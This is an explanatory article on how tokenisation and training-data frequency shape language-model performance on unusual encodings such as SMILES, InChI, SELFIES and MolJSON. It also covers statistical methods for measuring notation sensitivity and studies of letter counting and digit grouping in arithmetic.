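# How tokenisation and training-data frequency affect language models on unusual encodings

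## What does a language model receive when it reads an unusual encoding?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads and produces text. People can write most content in more than one way. A chemist can refer to a molecule by a systematic name or by a compact string of atom symbols, a number can appear in digits or in words, and a cipher can turn an English sentence into apparently random letters. Each of these ways of writing is an encoding, though for molecules and numbers it is usually called a notation. Changing the encoding does not change the content, yet language models often answer the same question differently when it is encoded differently.

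Researchers usually explain a language model's performance on unusual encodings by either tokenisation or training-data frequency. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and unusual strings break into awkward chunks. Models also learn from huge collections of text in which some encodings are common and others are rare. A third explanation is how explicitly the encoding states what a task needs. The phrase "eight carbon atoms" contains the number, while the reader has to count the letters in the string CCCCCCCC. Chemistry is a convenient field for comparing these explanations because software can check whether two strings denote the same molecule. No such check exists for two paraphrases of an English sentence.

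### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before a model processes any text, a separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with an integer from a fixed list, the vocabulary. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) gives a vocabulary size of 151,669 entries for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. For each integer, the model looks up a long list of numbers that it learned in training. All further computation uses those lists, so the model never receives the letters inside a token.

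What comes out is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Writing $x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}$ for the tokens so far, the model estimates

$$P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

the chance that $x_i$ comes next. To produce an answer, the system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The main phase of training works on the same quantity. The model processes a stretch of existing text and assigns some probability $p$ to the token that actually follows, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to lower $-\log p$, averaged over a vast number of positions. Nothing in this objective mentions molecules or ciphers. Skill with a notation develops in this phase only so far as it helps to predict the next token.

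Whole words are a poor choice of unit because no list of words is ever complete. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use Heaps' law to describe the problem. Under this law, a text of $N$ words contains about $kN^{\beta}$ distinct words, with reported values of $\beta$ from 0.44 to 0.56 or higher. At $\beta = 0.5$, a collection a hundred times as long contains ten times as many distinct words, so new ones keep appearing. Some languages, such as Chinese and Thai, also don't mark word boundaries with spaces.

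Splitting text into single characters avoids the problem of unknown words but makes the sequence much longer. Wadell, Bhutani and Viswanathan (2024) note in *Tokenization for Molecular Foundation Models* that the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the sequence length. Doubling the number of tokens therefore roughly quadruples that computation. Nearly all current models compromise by using subword tokenisation, which gives frequent words their own token and breaks everything else into smaller pieces.

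### Byte-pair encoding

Most tokenisers learn their pieces with byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method from 1994. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) so that a translation system could handle words absent from its training text. They reasoned that such words often consist of familiar parts. Of 100 rare words in their German data, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used *Transformers* library, byte-pair encoding is the most popular tokenisation algorithm in the library, and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 models all use it.

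Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Hugging Face's tutorial *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* applies the method to a corpus of five distinct words: "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The pair u+g appears in "hug", "pug" and "hugs", a total of 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 times, more than any other pair, so "ug" becomes the first new token. The tutorial carries out three merges, and the fourth can be found by the same counting.

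| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | Runner-up | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | p + u (17) | ug |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | h + ug (15) | un |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | p + un (12) | hug |
| 4 | p + un | 12 | p + ug and hug + s (5 each) | pun |

The vocabulary now has eleven entries, the seven letters and four merges. The pair p+u never becomes a token, although it was the second most frequent pair in the first count, with 17 occurrences. The first merge joined the u of "pug" to the g, which reduced the count of p+u to 12, and the second joined the u of "pun" to the n, which reduced it to zero. The algorithm splits words based on these pair counts and not on meaning, but the splits sometimes match meaningful parts of words, as in "hug" + "s".

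To tokenise new text, the program splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "bug" becomes b + ug, although it never occurred in the corpus, and "unhug" becomes un + hug. This toy tokeniser has no token for a letter outside its starting vocabulary, such as the t in "thug". Many real tokenisers, beginning with GPT-2's, avoid this problem by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, instead of from letters. They can turn every character in every script into a sequence of tokens. A model with such a tokeniser can therefore receive any encoding, but unusual ones tend to be split into more and smaller tokens.

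Large pieces cause a different difficulty. In SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule by following its atoms and bonds, octane is CCCCCCCC, with one C for each of the eight carbon atoms in its chain and the hydrogens left out. Suppose a tokeniser's training text contained enough runs of capital C for it to learn two merges, first C + C into CC and later CC + CC into CCCC. The first merge turns octane into CC CC CC CC, and the second turns that into CCCC CCCC. The model then receives the same integer twice instead of one integer for each carbon atom.

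| Molecule | SMILES | Tokens under the two merges | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butane | CCCC | CCCC | 1 |
| Pentane | CCCCC | CCCC C | 2 |
| Hexane | CCCCCC | CCCC CC | 2 |
| Heptane | CCCCCCC | CCCC CC C | 3 |
| Octane | CCCCCCCC | CCCC CCCC | 2 |

Octane has one more carbon than heptane but one fewer token. Actual tokenisers merge characters differently, depending on the text they were trained on, and some may encode the whole run as a single token. When a tokeniser merges a run of Cs into larger tokens, a model has to know how many Cs each token contains and add them up to count the atoms. It can learn these lengths, for instance from texts that spell strings out letter by letter, but it has to recall them because the input does not show them. Merged runs may therefore be one cause of the counting errors that models make on SMILES strings.

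### Two routes for frequency

Frequency affects tokenisation because pair counts determine which strings become single tokens. A general-purpose tokeniser learns its merges from text that contains far more ordinary prose and computer code than chemistry, so English and programming languages probably have much influence on where it splits a chemical string.

The other route runs through the training of the model itself, in which a common notation supplies many more next tokens to predict, and so more practice, than a rare one. The simplest kind of language model shows the effect in its barest form. An n-gram model, which Wadell and colleagues use as a cheap stand-in for large neural networks, predicts a token from the $n-1$ tokens before it by counting:

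$$P(t \mid h) = \frac{c(h, t) + 1}{c(h) + V}$$

Here $h$ is the context (the $n-1$ earlier tokens), and $t is a candidate for the next token. In the training text, the context occurred $c(h)$ times, and $t$ came directly after it $c(h, t)$ times. $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and the added 1 keeps unseen sequences from getting probability zero. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and, in some notation, a particular context always has the same successor. The probability the model gives that successor then depends only on how often the context occurred in training. If it occurred 9,000 times, the probability is 9,001/10,000, or about 90%. If it occurred ten times, the probability is 11/1,010, or about 1%. If it never occurred, the probability is 1/1,000, the same as for every other token.

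A neural network relies far less on exact matches than the n-gram formula does. It can apply what it learned in one context to similar ones, and it may need few examples of a notation with clear rules, or perhaps only an explanation in the prompt. The formula therefore shows that accuracy falls as an encoding gets rarer, but little else. How steeply it falls has to be measured for each model and encoding.

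Tokenisation and training-data frequency usually affect a model together. A sentence in an uncommon cipher breaks into small fragments and is also a kind of text that is rare in the training data, so we can't tell from a wrong answer which of the two caused it. The two effects can also occur separately. For example, a new format may use punctuation and keywords that are common in computer code, so its pieces are familiar but their arrangement is new.

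Researchers can also separate the routes deliberately, because a vocabulary nearly always allows several ways to split the same text. With the eleven tokens of the toy example, "hugs" can be split as hug + s, h + ug + s, or h + u + g + s. The tokeniser itself produces the first split, called the default tokenisation, and the other two are alternative tokenisations. Researchers can feed the model an alternative to change the tokens without changing the characters.

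### One molecule in five notations

Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, has two carbon atoms. One is bonded to three hydrogens. The other is bonded to two oxygens, one by a double bond and one by a single bond, and the single-bonded oxygen holds the fourth hydrogen. A chemist would draw this as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. A text notation has to represent the graph as a string of characters.

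| Notation | Acetic acid | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| IUPAC name | ethanoic acid | Systematic names that people can read, in papers and patents |
| SMILES | `CC(=O)O` | Compact storage and processing by software |
| InChI | `InChI=1S/C2H4O2/c1-2(3)4/h1H3,(H,3,4)` | One unique identifier per molecule, for databases |
| SELFIES | `[C][C][=Branch1][C][=O][O]` | Output from generative models that always decodes to a valid molecule |

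The fifth notation, MolJSON, is longer:

```
{"atoms": [{"id": "C1", "element": "C"},
           {"id": "C2", "element": "C"},
           {"id": "O1", "element": "O"},
           {"id": "O2", "element": "O"}],
 "bonds": [{"source": "C1", "target": "C2", "order": 1},
           {"source": "C2", "target": "O1", "order": 2},
           {"source": "C2", "target": "O2", "order": 1}],
 "charges": null, "aromatic_n_h": null}
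```

Chemical notations have tended to follow the technology of their day. Raja and colleagues recount that an early one, the Wiswesser Line Notation of 1954, suited punched cards. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) introduced MolJSON in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, arguing that the established formats date from a time when people or conventional programs read them.

An IUPAC name follows the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry and consists of word parts with fixed meanings. In "ethanoic acid", *eth-* means two carbons, *-an-* means that a single bond joins them, and *-oic acid* names the group formed by the second carbon and its two oxygens. The name identifies the chemically important group but doesn't list individual atoms, so a reader has to know what an *-oic acid* contains to find the oxygens. The everyday name "acetic acid" gives even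 less structural information because its first word has no part that means two carbons. A model can connect it with a structure only through facts it has learned.

SMILES shows the atoms, apart from hydrogen. In `CC(=O)O`, the first C is the carbon with three hydrogens, and the second is the carbon bonded to it. The parentheses enclose a side branch, an oxygen attached by a double bond (`=`), and the final O is the other oxygen. The reader has to supply the hydrogens from the rules of valence, which fix how many bonds each element normally forms, and work out that the last O is attached to the second carbon, not to the oxygen printed just before it. Rings make this harder. Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons, is written `C1CCCCC1`. The repeated digit 1 joins the first atom to the last, so two neighbours in the molecule are at opposite ends of the string.

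Subword tokens can also obscure chemical differences in a SMILES string. A lower-case letter marks an atom in an aromatic ring such as benzene's, so `Sc` can mean a sulfur atom bonded to a ring carbon, while `[Sc]` is the metal scandium. Wadell and colleagues report that this ambiguity occurs more than half a million times in PubChem, a public database of compounds, and that the tokeniser of ChemBERTa, a model for chemistry, uses a single token for both. They leave open how much harm this does. Most models built for molecules distinguish the two by giving each atom one token, but general-purpose tokenisers don't do this.

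InChI, the International Chemical Identifier, describes a molecule in layers separated by slashes. The formula comes first, so a reader can copy the number of carbons in acetic acid, 2, directly from `C2H4O2`. The remaining layers take more effort to interpret. In `c1-2(3)4`, the digits number the atoms in the order they appear in the formula, skipping hydrogens, so 1 and 2 are the carbons and 3 and 4 are the oxygens. This layer records which atoms are connected but not which bond is double. The last layer assigns three hydrogens to atom 1 and the fourth to atoms 3 and 4 jointly, as if the two oxygens were interchangeable.

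Machine-learning models that generate SMILES sometimes produce invalid strings, such as ones with an unclosed parenthesis or a carbon with five bonds. SELFIES, introduced in 2020, prevents this with a decoder that turns any sequence of its symbols into a molecule that obeys the valence rules. This guarantee makes the notation harder to read. In the string for acetic acid, the third `[C]` follows a branch symbol, so the decoder treats it as a number that gives the length of the branch, and counting the `[C]` symbols would give three carbons instead of two. DeepSMILES, from 2018, had a similar aim but changed SMILES less. It drops opening parentheses and paired ring digits, so acetic acid becomes `CC=O)O`.

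MolJSON lists the molecule's graph in JSON, a general format for exchanging data between programs. Each atom has an identifier and an element, and each bond names the two atoms it joins, so a reader doesn't have to reconstruct a walk or know any naming rules. Hydrogens are mostly implicit here too, and so are chemical groups. A reader can tell that the molecule is an acid only by noticing that one carbon has a double bond to O1 and a single bond to O2. Chemical Markup Language (CML), designed around 2000 for exchanging molecules over the web, has a similar list of atoms and bonds and can also record the number of hydrogens on each atom. Formats of this kind are structured notations. The older MOL V2000 file also lists atoms and bonds, but it puts them in numeric columns and includes coordinates for every atom.

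These notations differ in familiarity as well as layout. Runcie and colleagues describe SMILES as ubiquitous in chemical databases and IUPAC names as widely used in papers and patents, and they suspect that SELFIES is uncommon in public data. MolJSON appeared only in 2026, so it is very unlikely to be in the training data of models released earlier, though that data will have included a great deal of other JSON. Comparing SMILES with MolJSON therefore changes at least three things at once: the tokens, the amount of exposure to the format in training, and how much of the graph the text lists explicitly.

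### Canonical and randomised SMILES

The walk that produces a SMILES string can begin at any atom and take the branches in any order. Acetic acid can therefore be written as `CC(=O)O` or, starting from the oxygen that carries the hydrogen, as `OC(=O)C`. It has only four atoms other than hydrogen, yet it has twelve such strings if every branch except the last goes in parentheses and no optional symbols are added: two starting from each of the three outer atoms and six from the central carbon. The number grows quickly for larger molecules.

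Databases need one fixed string per molecule, so chemistry programs apply ordering rules that always select the same walk through the molecule. The resulting string is called the canonical SMILES. Different programs use different rules, so a string is canonical only relative to a particular program. For acetic acid, RDKit, a free toolkit that many of these studies use, selects `CC(=O)O`. A program produces a randomised SMILES by picking the starting atom and the route at random. Isomeric SMILES adds marks for isotopes and for the handedness of a molecule, but acetic acid in its ordinary form needs neither.

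Canonical strings make the software check possible. To decide whether two SMILES strings denote the same molecule, a program parses each into a graph, writes out the canonical SMILES of both graphs and compares the results character by character. Runcie and colleagues grade their models' answers this way, after using a tool named OPSIN to convert any IUPAC names into SMILES. Researchers can also use the check to confirm that a rewritten string still denotes the same molecule. The rewritten string is still SMILES, but its tokens may be different. `CC(=O)O` and `OC(=O)C` denote the same molecule, but under the two merges from the octane example, only the first contains the token `CC`.

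Structured notations have this freedom too. The four atoms and three bonds of the MolJSON text above can appear in 4! × 3! = 144 different orders, even without renaming any atoms. Reordering them doesn't change how a reader finds a bond, because each bond entry still lists the two atoms it connects. In SMILES, the positions of the symbols encode the structure, so a reader has to follow a different path through the molecule when the order changes.

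Papers on tokenisation use "canonical" in a sense unrelated to canonical SMILES. The canonical tokenisation of a text is the split that the model's tokeniser produces by default, and any other split is non-canonical. A randomised SMILES string normally reaches a model in its canonical tokenisation, and an experimenter can feed in a canonical SMILES string with a non-canonical tokenisation.

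## How is sensitivity to notation measured?

Researchers measure sensitivity to notation with a paired design, in which they ask a model the same questions about the same items and change only the notation. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, did this with 896 approved drugs. They asked seven questions about each drug, such as whether it contains a benzene ring and what condition it treats. They repeated each question with the drug's everyday name, IUPAC name and canonical SMILES, changing only the opening words of the prompt. Each model therefore received 18,816 prompts.

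The comparison is fair only if both strings denote the same molecule. Software can confirm this directly for two SMILES strings, but an everyday name has to be looked up in a database. Saadi and Wang took their IUPAC names from PubChem and checked the matches with the InChIKey, a short code that software computes from an InChI. They compared only the part of the code that describes how the atoms connect, so they could have matched a drug to the name of its mirror image. They also left out salts and mixtures, where a name may cover only one component of the structure.

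To find out whether notation changes a prediction, researchers also have to give both versions of a molecule's string to the same trained model. Kikuchi, Yoshikai and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular notation can act as a shortcut in AI benchmark evaluation*, used a neural network to turn SMILES strings into lists of numbers. They trained one classifier on the strings as the datasets supplied them and another on strings rewritten by RDKit. On SIDER, a dataset of drug side effects, the network could reconstruct 19% of the molecules from the supplied strings and 95% from the rewritten ones. Yet the two classifiers scored almost the same, presumably because each had adapted to its own version of the strings.

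### Gap, flips and consistency

Suppose researchers test $N$ molecules in notations A and B. The model is right in both notations on $n_{11}$ molecules, only in A on $n_{10}$, only in B on $n_{01}$, and in neither on $n_{00}$. Its accuracy in each notation is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_A = \frac{n_{11} + n_{10}}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_B = \frac{n_{11} + n_{01}}{N}.$$

The notation gap is the difference between the two accuracies. The flip rate is the share of molecules on which correctness changes with the notation:

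$$\text{gap} = \frac{n_{10} - n_{01}}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{n_{10} + n_{01}}{N}.$$

Two invented results with 100 molecules show how far these measures can diverge.

| | Even split | Lopsided split |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both notations | 50 | 50 |
| Right only in A | 20 | 30 |
| Right only in B | 20 | 10 |
| Right in neither | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy in A | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy in B | 70% | 60% |
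| Notation gap | 0 points | 20 points |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |

In the even split, the model's correctness changes on 40 molecules but the two average accuracies are identical, so reporting only the accuracies would hide the changes.

The gap and the flip rate also diverge in real results. On the benzene question, Saadi and Wang found that ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a model specialised for chemistry, was right only from the SMILES on 198 drugs and only from the everyday name on 37, a gap of 18 points and a flip rate of 26%. For Qwen2-72B, a larger general-purpose model, the counts were 215 and 96, so its gap was smaller (13 points) but its flip rate was higher (35%). The direction of the gap also depends on the question. Models did better with everyday names than with SMILES when they had to say what a drug treats, so averaging over all the questions would have partly cancelled the effect.

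Consistency is the share of items on which the model gives the same answer in both notations, whether or not that answer is right. If each question has one right answer, the 50 molecules in the table that the model gets right in both notations are consistent, and the 40 flips are not. The 10 that it gets wrong in both may or may not be consistent, because two wrong answers can differ. Consistency is therefore between 50% and 60% in both columns. On yes/no questions, two wrong answers must be the same, so consistency is 100% minus the flip rate.

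High consistency can be worthless. Yan, Chen and Cho (2025), in *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*, trained several models on paired SMILES strings and IUPAC names. On ClinTox, a yes/no dataset about drug toxicity, one of them reached 100% consistency and was 92.4% accurate in both notations. A model that gave every molecule the commoner label would do equally well. Yan and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance, which for two labels with frequencies $p_0$ and $p_1$ is

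$$p_0^2 + p_1^2.$$

For ClinTox, the baseline subtracted from raw consistency is 85.9%, so even perfect agreement gives an adjusted consistency of only 14.1 points. Adjusted values from tasks with different label frequencies therefore aren't directly comparable. The researchers also report false consistency, the rate of agreement among items that the model gets wrong in both notations. Adding a training penalty for disagreement between notations raised consistency but hardly changed accuracy.

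### Testing the gap

McNemar's test, which Saadi and Wang use, checks whether a gap could be due to chance. It ignores the molecules on which correctness stays the same. If neither notation has an advantage, each flip is equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The lopsided split has 40 flips, so A should win about 20 of them, with a variance of $40 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 10$. It actually wins 30. The squared deviation divided by the variance is $(30 - 20)^2 / 10 = 10$, which is the same as McNemar's statistic:

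$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{10} - n_{01})^2}{n_{10} + n_{01}} = \frac{(30 - 10)^2}{40} = 10.$$

Chance would produce a value of 10 or more about 0.16% of the time, and the usual threshold for significance is 3.84. Saadi and Wang use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 9.0 here. Without this correction, the statistic for the even split is zero. McNemar's test detects only a lopsided effect, so it can't rule out that notation matters for individual molecules.

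A confidence interval also shows how large the gap may be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the interval from the differences on individual questions. He was comparing two models, but the same formula works for two notations. Each molecule gets a difference $d_i$ of 1, −1 or 0, and the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(d)/N}$. In the lopsided split, the standard error is about 6 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 8 to 32 points.

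The paired bootstrap produces a similar interval by simulation. A program draws 100 molecules at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each molecule's two scores together, recalculates the gap and repeats this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Raja and colleagues use 10,000 draws to compare every notation with the top scorer. They count a notation as tied with the top scorer if the test can't distinguish the two. A tie may mean that the two notations work equally well or that the test was too small to detect a difference.

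Extra strings for the same molecule add less information than extra molecules. Miller describes a similar case in MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each problem raised it to 1.62. A study that uses ten randomised SMILES strings per molecule has the same problem and should resample whole molecules rather than individual strings.

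### Separating notation from noise

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so it may answer the same prompt differently on another run. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four open models on ordinary question-answering tasks, running each prompt five times. In 42.3% of cases, the five runs produced more than one answer.

Random variation of this kind can account for the whole even split. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on every molecule, whatever the notation. The probability that one of two runs is right and the other wrong is then $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$, slightly more than the 40% in the table. Random variation affects the gap less, since random flips go in both directions and tend to cancel.

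Researchers therefore need a noise baseline, which they can get by running each notation at least twice. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model is right on molecule $i$ in notation A, and $q_i$ its chance in notation B. If runs are independent, one run in each notation produces a flip with probability $p_i(1-q_i) + q_i(1-p_i)$. Two runs in A produce one with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, and two runs in B with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$. Subtracting the average of the two same-notation rates from the rate between notations leaves

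$$(p_i - q_i)^2.$$

The excess over the baseline is thus the squared change in the model's chance of being right, averaged over the molecules. If repeated runs flip on 30% of molecules in A and 34% in B, the baseline for the even split is 32% and the excess is 8 points. The typical change per molecule is then $\sqrt{0.08}$, or about 28 percentage points, so the notation would matter a great deal even though the gap is zero.

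More runs also make the estimate of the gap more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise due to the choice of questions, and finds that the noise in the answers is usually larger in paired comparisons of models. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

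Saadi and Wang use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and makes repeated runs nearly identical. But if the chance of a correct "yes" is 51% in one notation and 49% in the other, greedy decoding turns that trivial difference into a different answer. Miller advises against lowering the randomness of sampling just to reduce noise, partly because it can make scores vary more from question to question.

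With greedy decoding, a harmless change to the input makes a better baseline than a second run. Kikuchi and colleagues tested whether a model responded to the way SMILES marks aromatic rings, either with lower-case letters or with alternating single and double bonds. Rewriting a string can also alter the order of its atoms, so as a control they had RDKit regenerate each string with its original ring marks. The model's predictions stayed close to those for the original strings. In a further test, they changed the ring marks but kept the atoms and bonds in the same order, and the predictions still shifted.

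### Scoring by chemical equivalence

A grader that compares answers with `CC(=O)O` character by character would reject eleven of the twelve SMILES strings for acetic acid. A fair grader accepts any string that decodes to the right molecule, which a program can check by comparing canonical SMILES or InChIKeys. With OPSIN, a grader can also accept an unusual but correct IUPAC name. But OPSIN can't read every valid name, so names could look a little harder to write than they are.

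Consistency checks should also compare outputs in canonical form. Yan and colleagues count two outputs as a match if they are identical. Taken literally, this would make `CC(=O)O` and `OC(=O)C` inconsistent answers, even though they represent the same molecule. For molecular formulas, Saadi and Wang compare the number of atoms of each element, so the order of the elements doesn't matter.

Reading a notation and writing it are separate skills. If a model reads one notation correctly 90% of the time and writes another correctly 50% of the time, it will translate from the first to the second correctly about 45% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Researchers can't tell from the translation score alone which step failed. To test reading, they can vary the input notation and ask for a number, such as how many bonds separate two atoms. To test writing, they can describe the requirements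 in plain words and vary the output notation. Runcie and colleagues use both kinds of task along with translation. Many different molecules can be correct in their writing task, so software checks whether the answer meets the requirements instead of comparing it with a reference molecule.

### Lessons from prompt formats

Models also react to changes in a prompt's wording and layout that have nothing to do with chemistry. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, describes tests in which small formatting changes moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median spread over 53 tasks was 6.4 points. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so the sizes may not carry over to current ones. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a test of 20 models in which paraphrasing the prompt could change which model came out ahead. Paraphrasing could presumably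 also change which of two notations scores higher, so a small gap measured with one prompt template is weak evidence of a real difference between them. Repeating the comparison with several templates would show whether the gap holds.

Mehta adds a measure that most studies of notation lack. He put the same questions in five templates with different instructions for the form of the answer, then calculated the ranges (highest minus lowest) of accuracy and parseability. Parseability is the share of outputs from which the grading program could extract an answer. Averaged over seven tasks, the accuracy range was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 points for Phi-4. Phi-4's problem was largely formatting. When the template required bare JSON, the model began 85.3% of its responses with the mark that opens a code block, and the program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of them. Mehta also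 capped every output at 24 tokens, which probably lowered scores on the template that called for reasoning before the answer.

Studies of molecular notation should also report separately whether outputs can be parsed, because a misplaced parenthesis in an otherwise correct structure is a different error from getting the molecule wrong. Confusing the two is a real risk in chemistry, where *CHEMSETS*, a benchmark suite for chemistry models, describes performance as highly sensitive to prompting and answer formatting.

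The range of scores tends to grow as researchers add notations, even if all the differences are noise, because it uses only the highest and lowest scores. Pairwise gaps with confidence intervals avoid this problem.

### Contamination and rare terms

A performance gap between two notations can reflect memory, even when the answers are scored well. If a model's training text contained a question's answer next to the SMILES string but not next to the IUPAC name, the model might do better with SMILES without reading the structure any better. Runcie and colleagues reduce this risk by using molecules that entered PubChem between October and December 2025, after the release of the GPT-5 models they tested, though some of those molecules may have appeared earlier in other sources. Raja and colleagues also reduce it by calculating the correct answers with RDKit and avoiding published datasets of laboratory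 results, though databases publish similar calculated properties.

Saadi and Wang chose approved drugs, which have a large literature. This suits their aim of finding out what a model can recall from each identifier, but it also changes what the gap means, because the word "aspirin" contains no structural information. A model can answer the benzene question from the name only by using what it has learned about aspirin.

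Studies of training-data frequency need yet another measure. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, define a performance gap between common and rare terms:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{most frequent } 10\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{least frequent } 10\%).$$

For multiplication, the terms are numbers such as 23 and 24. Razeghi and colleagues counted how often each number occurred in the Pile, the public text collection used to train the models. For each number, they then averaged the model's accuracy on problems that multiplied it, as the first factor, by the numbers from 1 to 50. If accuracy averaged 60% for the most frequent tenth of the numbers and 20% for the least frequent tenth, $\Delta$ would be 40 percentage points. The method requires access to the training text, which developers of commercial models rarely publish.

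The frequent and rare groups behind this performance gap contain different arithmetic problems, and frequent numbers may be easier for reasons other than frequency. Multiplying by 50, for example, is easier than multiplying by 47. Researchers could instead use a paired design, writing each problem's numbers in both a common and a rare notation, but that would also change the tokens.

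## When does splitting text into tokens cause errors?

Language models are known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", and the usual explanation is that they receive tokens instead of letters. A wrong count doesn't prove this plausible explanation, because a model may be able to spell the word and still miscount its letters. A better test is to split the same text into different tokens and check whether the error disappears. Ordinary English and plain numbers suit this test because models train on a great deal of both, which makes rarity a less likely cause of failure.

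### Letters inside tokens

Counting the r's in "strawberry" is like counting the carbon atoms in octane's SMILES string. If the tokeniser splits the word into straw + berry, the model has to recall how many r's each token contains and add the counts. Finding a letter's position takes more knowledge, because the model has to know the order of the letters inside its token and the length of every token before it.

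Models learn much of how their tokens are spelled. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), LLaMA3-8B spelled out 94.4% of single tokens without a mistake, and Amber-6.7B 58.9%. Every model tested got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell for later letters but stayed above 70% up to the fifth.

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested what models can do with this knowledge. They drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a general text collection and asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 four kinds of question.

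| Task | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | s in "mississippi" | 77.3% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon" | 48.0% |
| Find a letter's first position | e in "cheese" | 43.6% |
| Find a letter's last position | n in "cinnamon" | 32.4% |

The prompt required the models to answer with only a number, so they couldn't spell the word out first. The test is therefore a good measure of what a model can do without writing out intermediate steps, but its results are a poor guide to systems that do write them out.

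Models' accuracy at counting letters barely depended on how the tokeniser split the word, which suggests that tokenisation is not the main cause of miscounting. The correlation between the number of tokens and a correct count averaged −0.05 across the models, compared with −0.21 for word length and −0.31 for the true count. Models tended to undercount. Tokenisation had a clearer effect on tasks involving letter positions. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, did worse when the letter was inside a longer token, with correlations of about −0.25 on both position tasks. No other property that Uzan and Pinter measured predicted its errors as well. Still, a correlation of that size accounts for only about 6% of the variance in correctness, and averaged over all seven models, token length was not the best predictor on either task.

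A bias toward low answers would produce the same pattern in the counting results. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models counted letters with close to 33% accuracy, which is what random guessing would achieve. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to most questions, whatever the word. A model with this bias is right when the letter occurs once and wrong when it occurs three times, however the tokeniser splits the word. This may be why Mistral-7B, the weakest model overall in *CharBench*, counted letters correctly 72% of the time but found a letter's last position only 16% of the time.

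Another way to test the explanation is to give the model the missing letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes models in which the list of numbers for each token also includes information about its spelling. These models counted letters better, and their accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose by 5.9%. They still couldn't reverse words. When asked for "wheat" backwards, they typically wrote "wheat". Reversing a word also requires a procedure, which the spelling information didn't provide.

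### Digits in groups of three

Addition is a clearer case of harm. The tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and cuts longer numbers into groups of three starting from the left. People group digits from the right, as in 8,302,080, so that the last group always holds the hundreds, tens and units. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) compared the two groupings. Adding commas to the numbers forced grouping from the right, because no token in this vocabulary contains both a digit and a comma.

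| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

Grouping from the right breaks this problem into the three small sums 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. In other problems, a digit may also have to be carried from one group to the next. When digits are grouped from the left, the tokens in the answer don't line up with those in the numbers being added. The token 118 ends at the hundred thousands, while 830 and 352 end at the ten thousands, so the model has to combine parts of different tokens to get each part of the answer. This misalignment happens when the sum has more digits than either of the numbers being added.

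On 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, commas raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 from 75.6% to 97.8% and that of GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%. In a larger set of 1,300 problems without commas, GPT-3.5 solved about 94% of the 900 in which the sum was as long as one of the numbers, but only 8.25% of the 400 in which the sum was longer. In nearly all of those failures, it got the first three digits of the answer right but missed the fourth, where the second token begins. The number of carries, which makes addition harder for people, had no clear effect.

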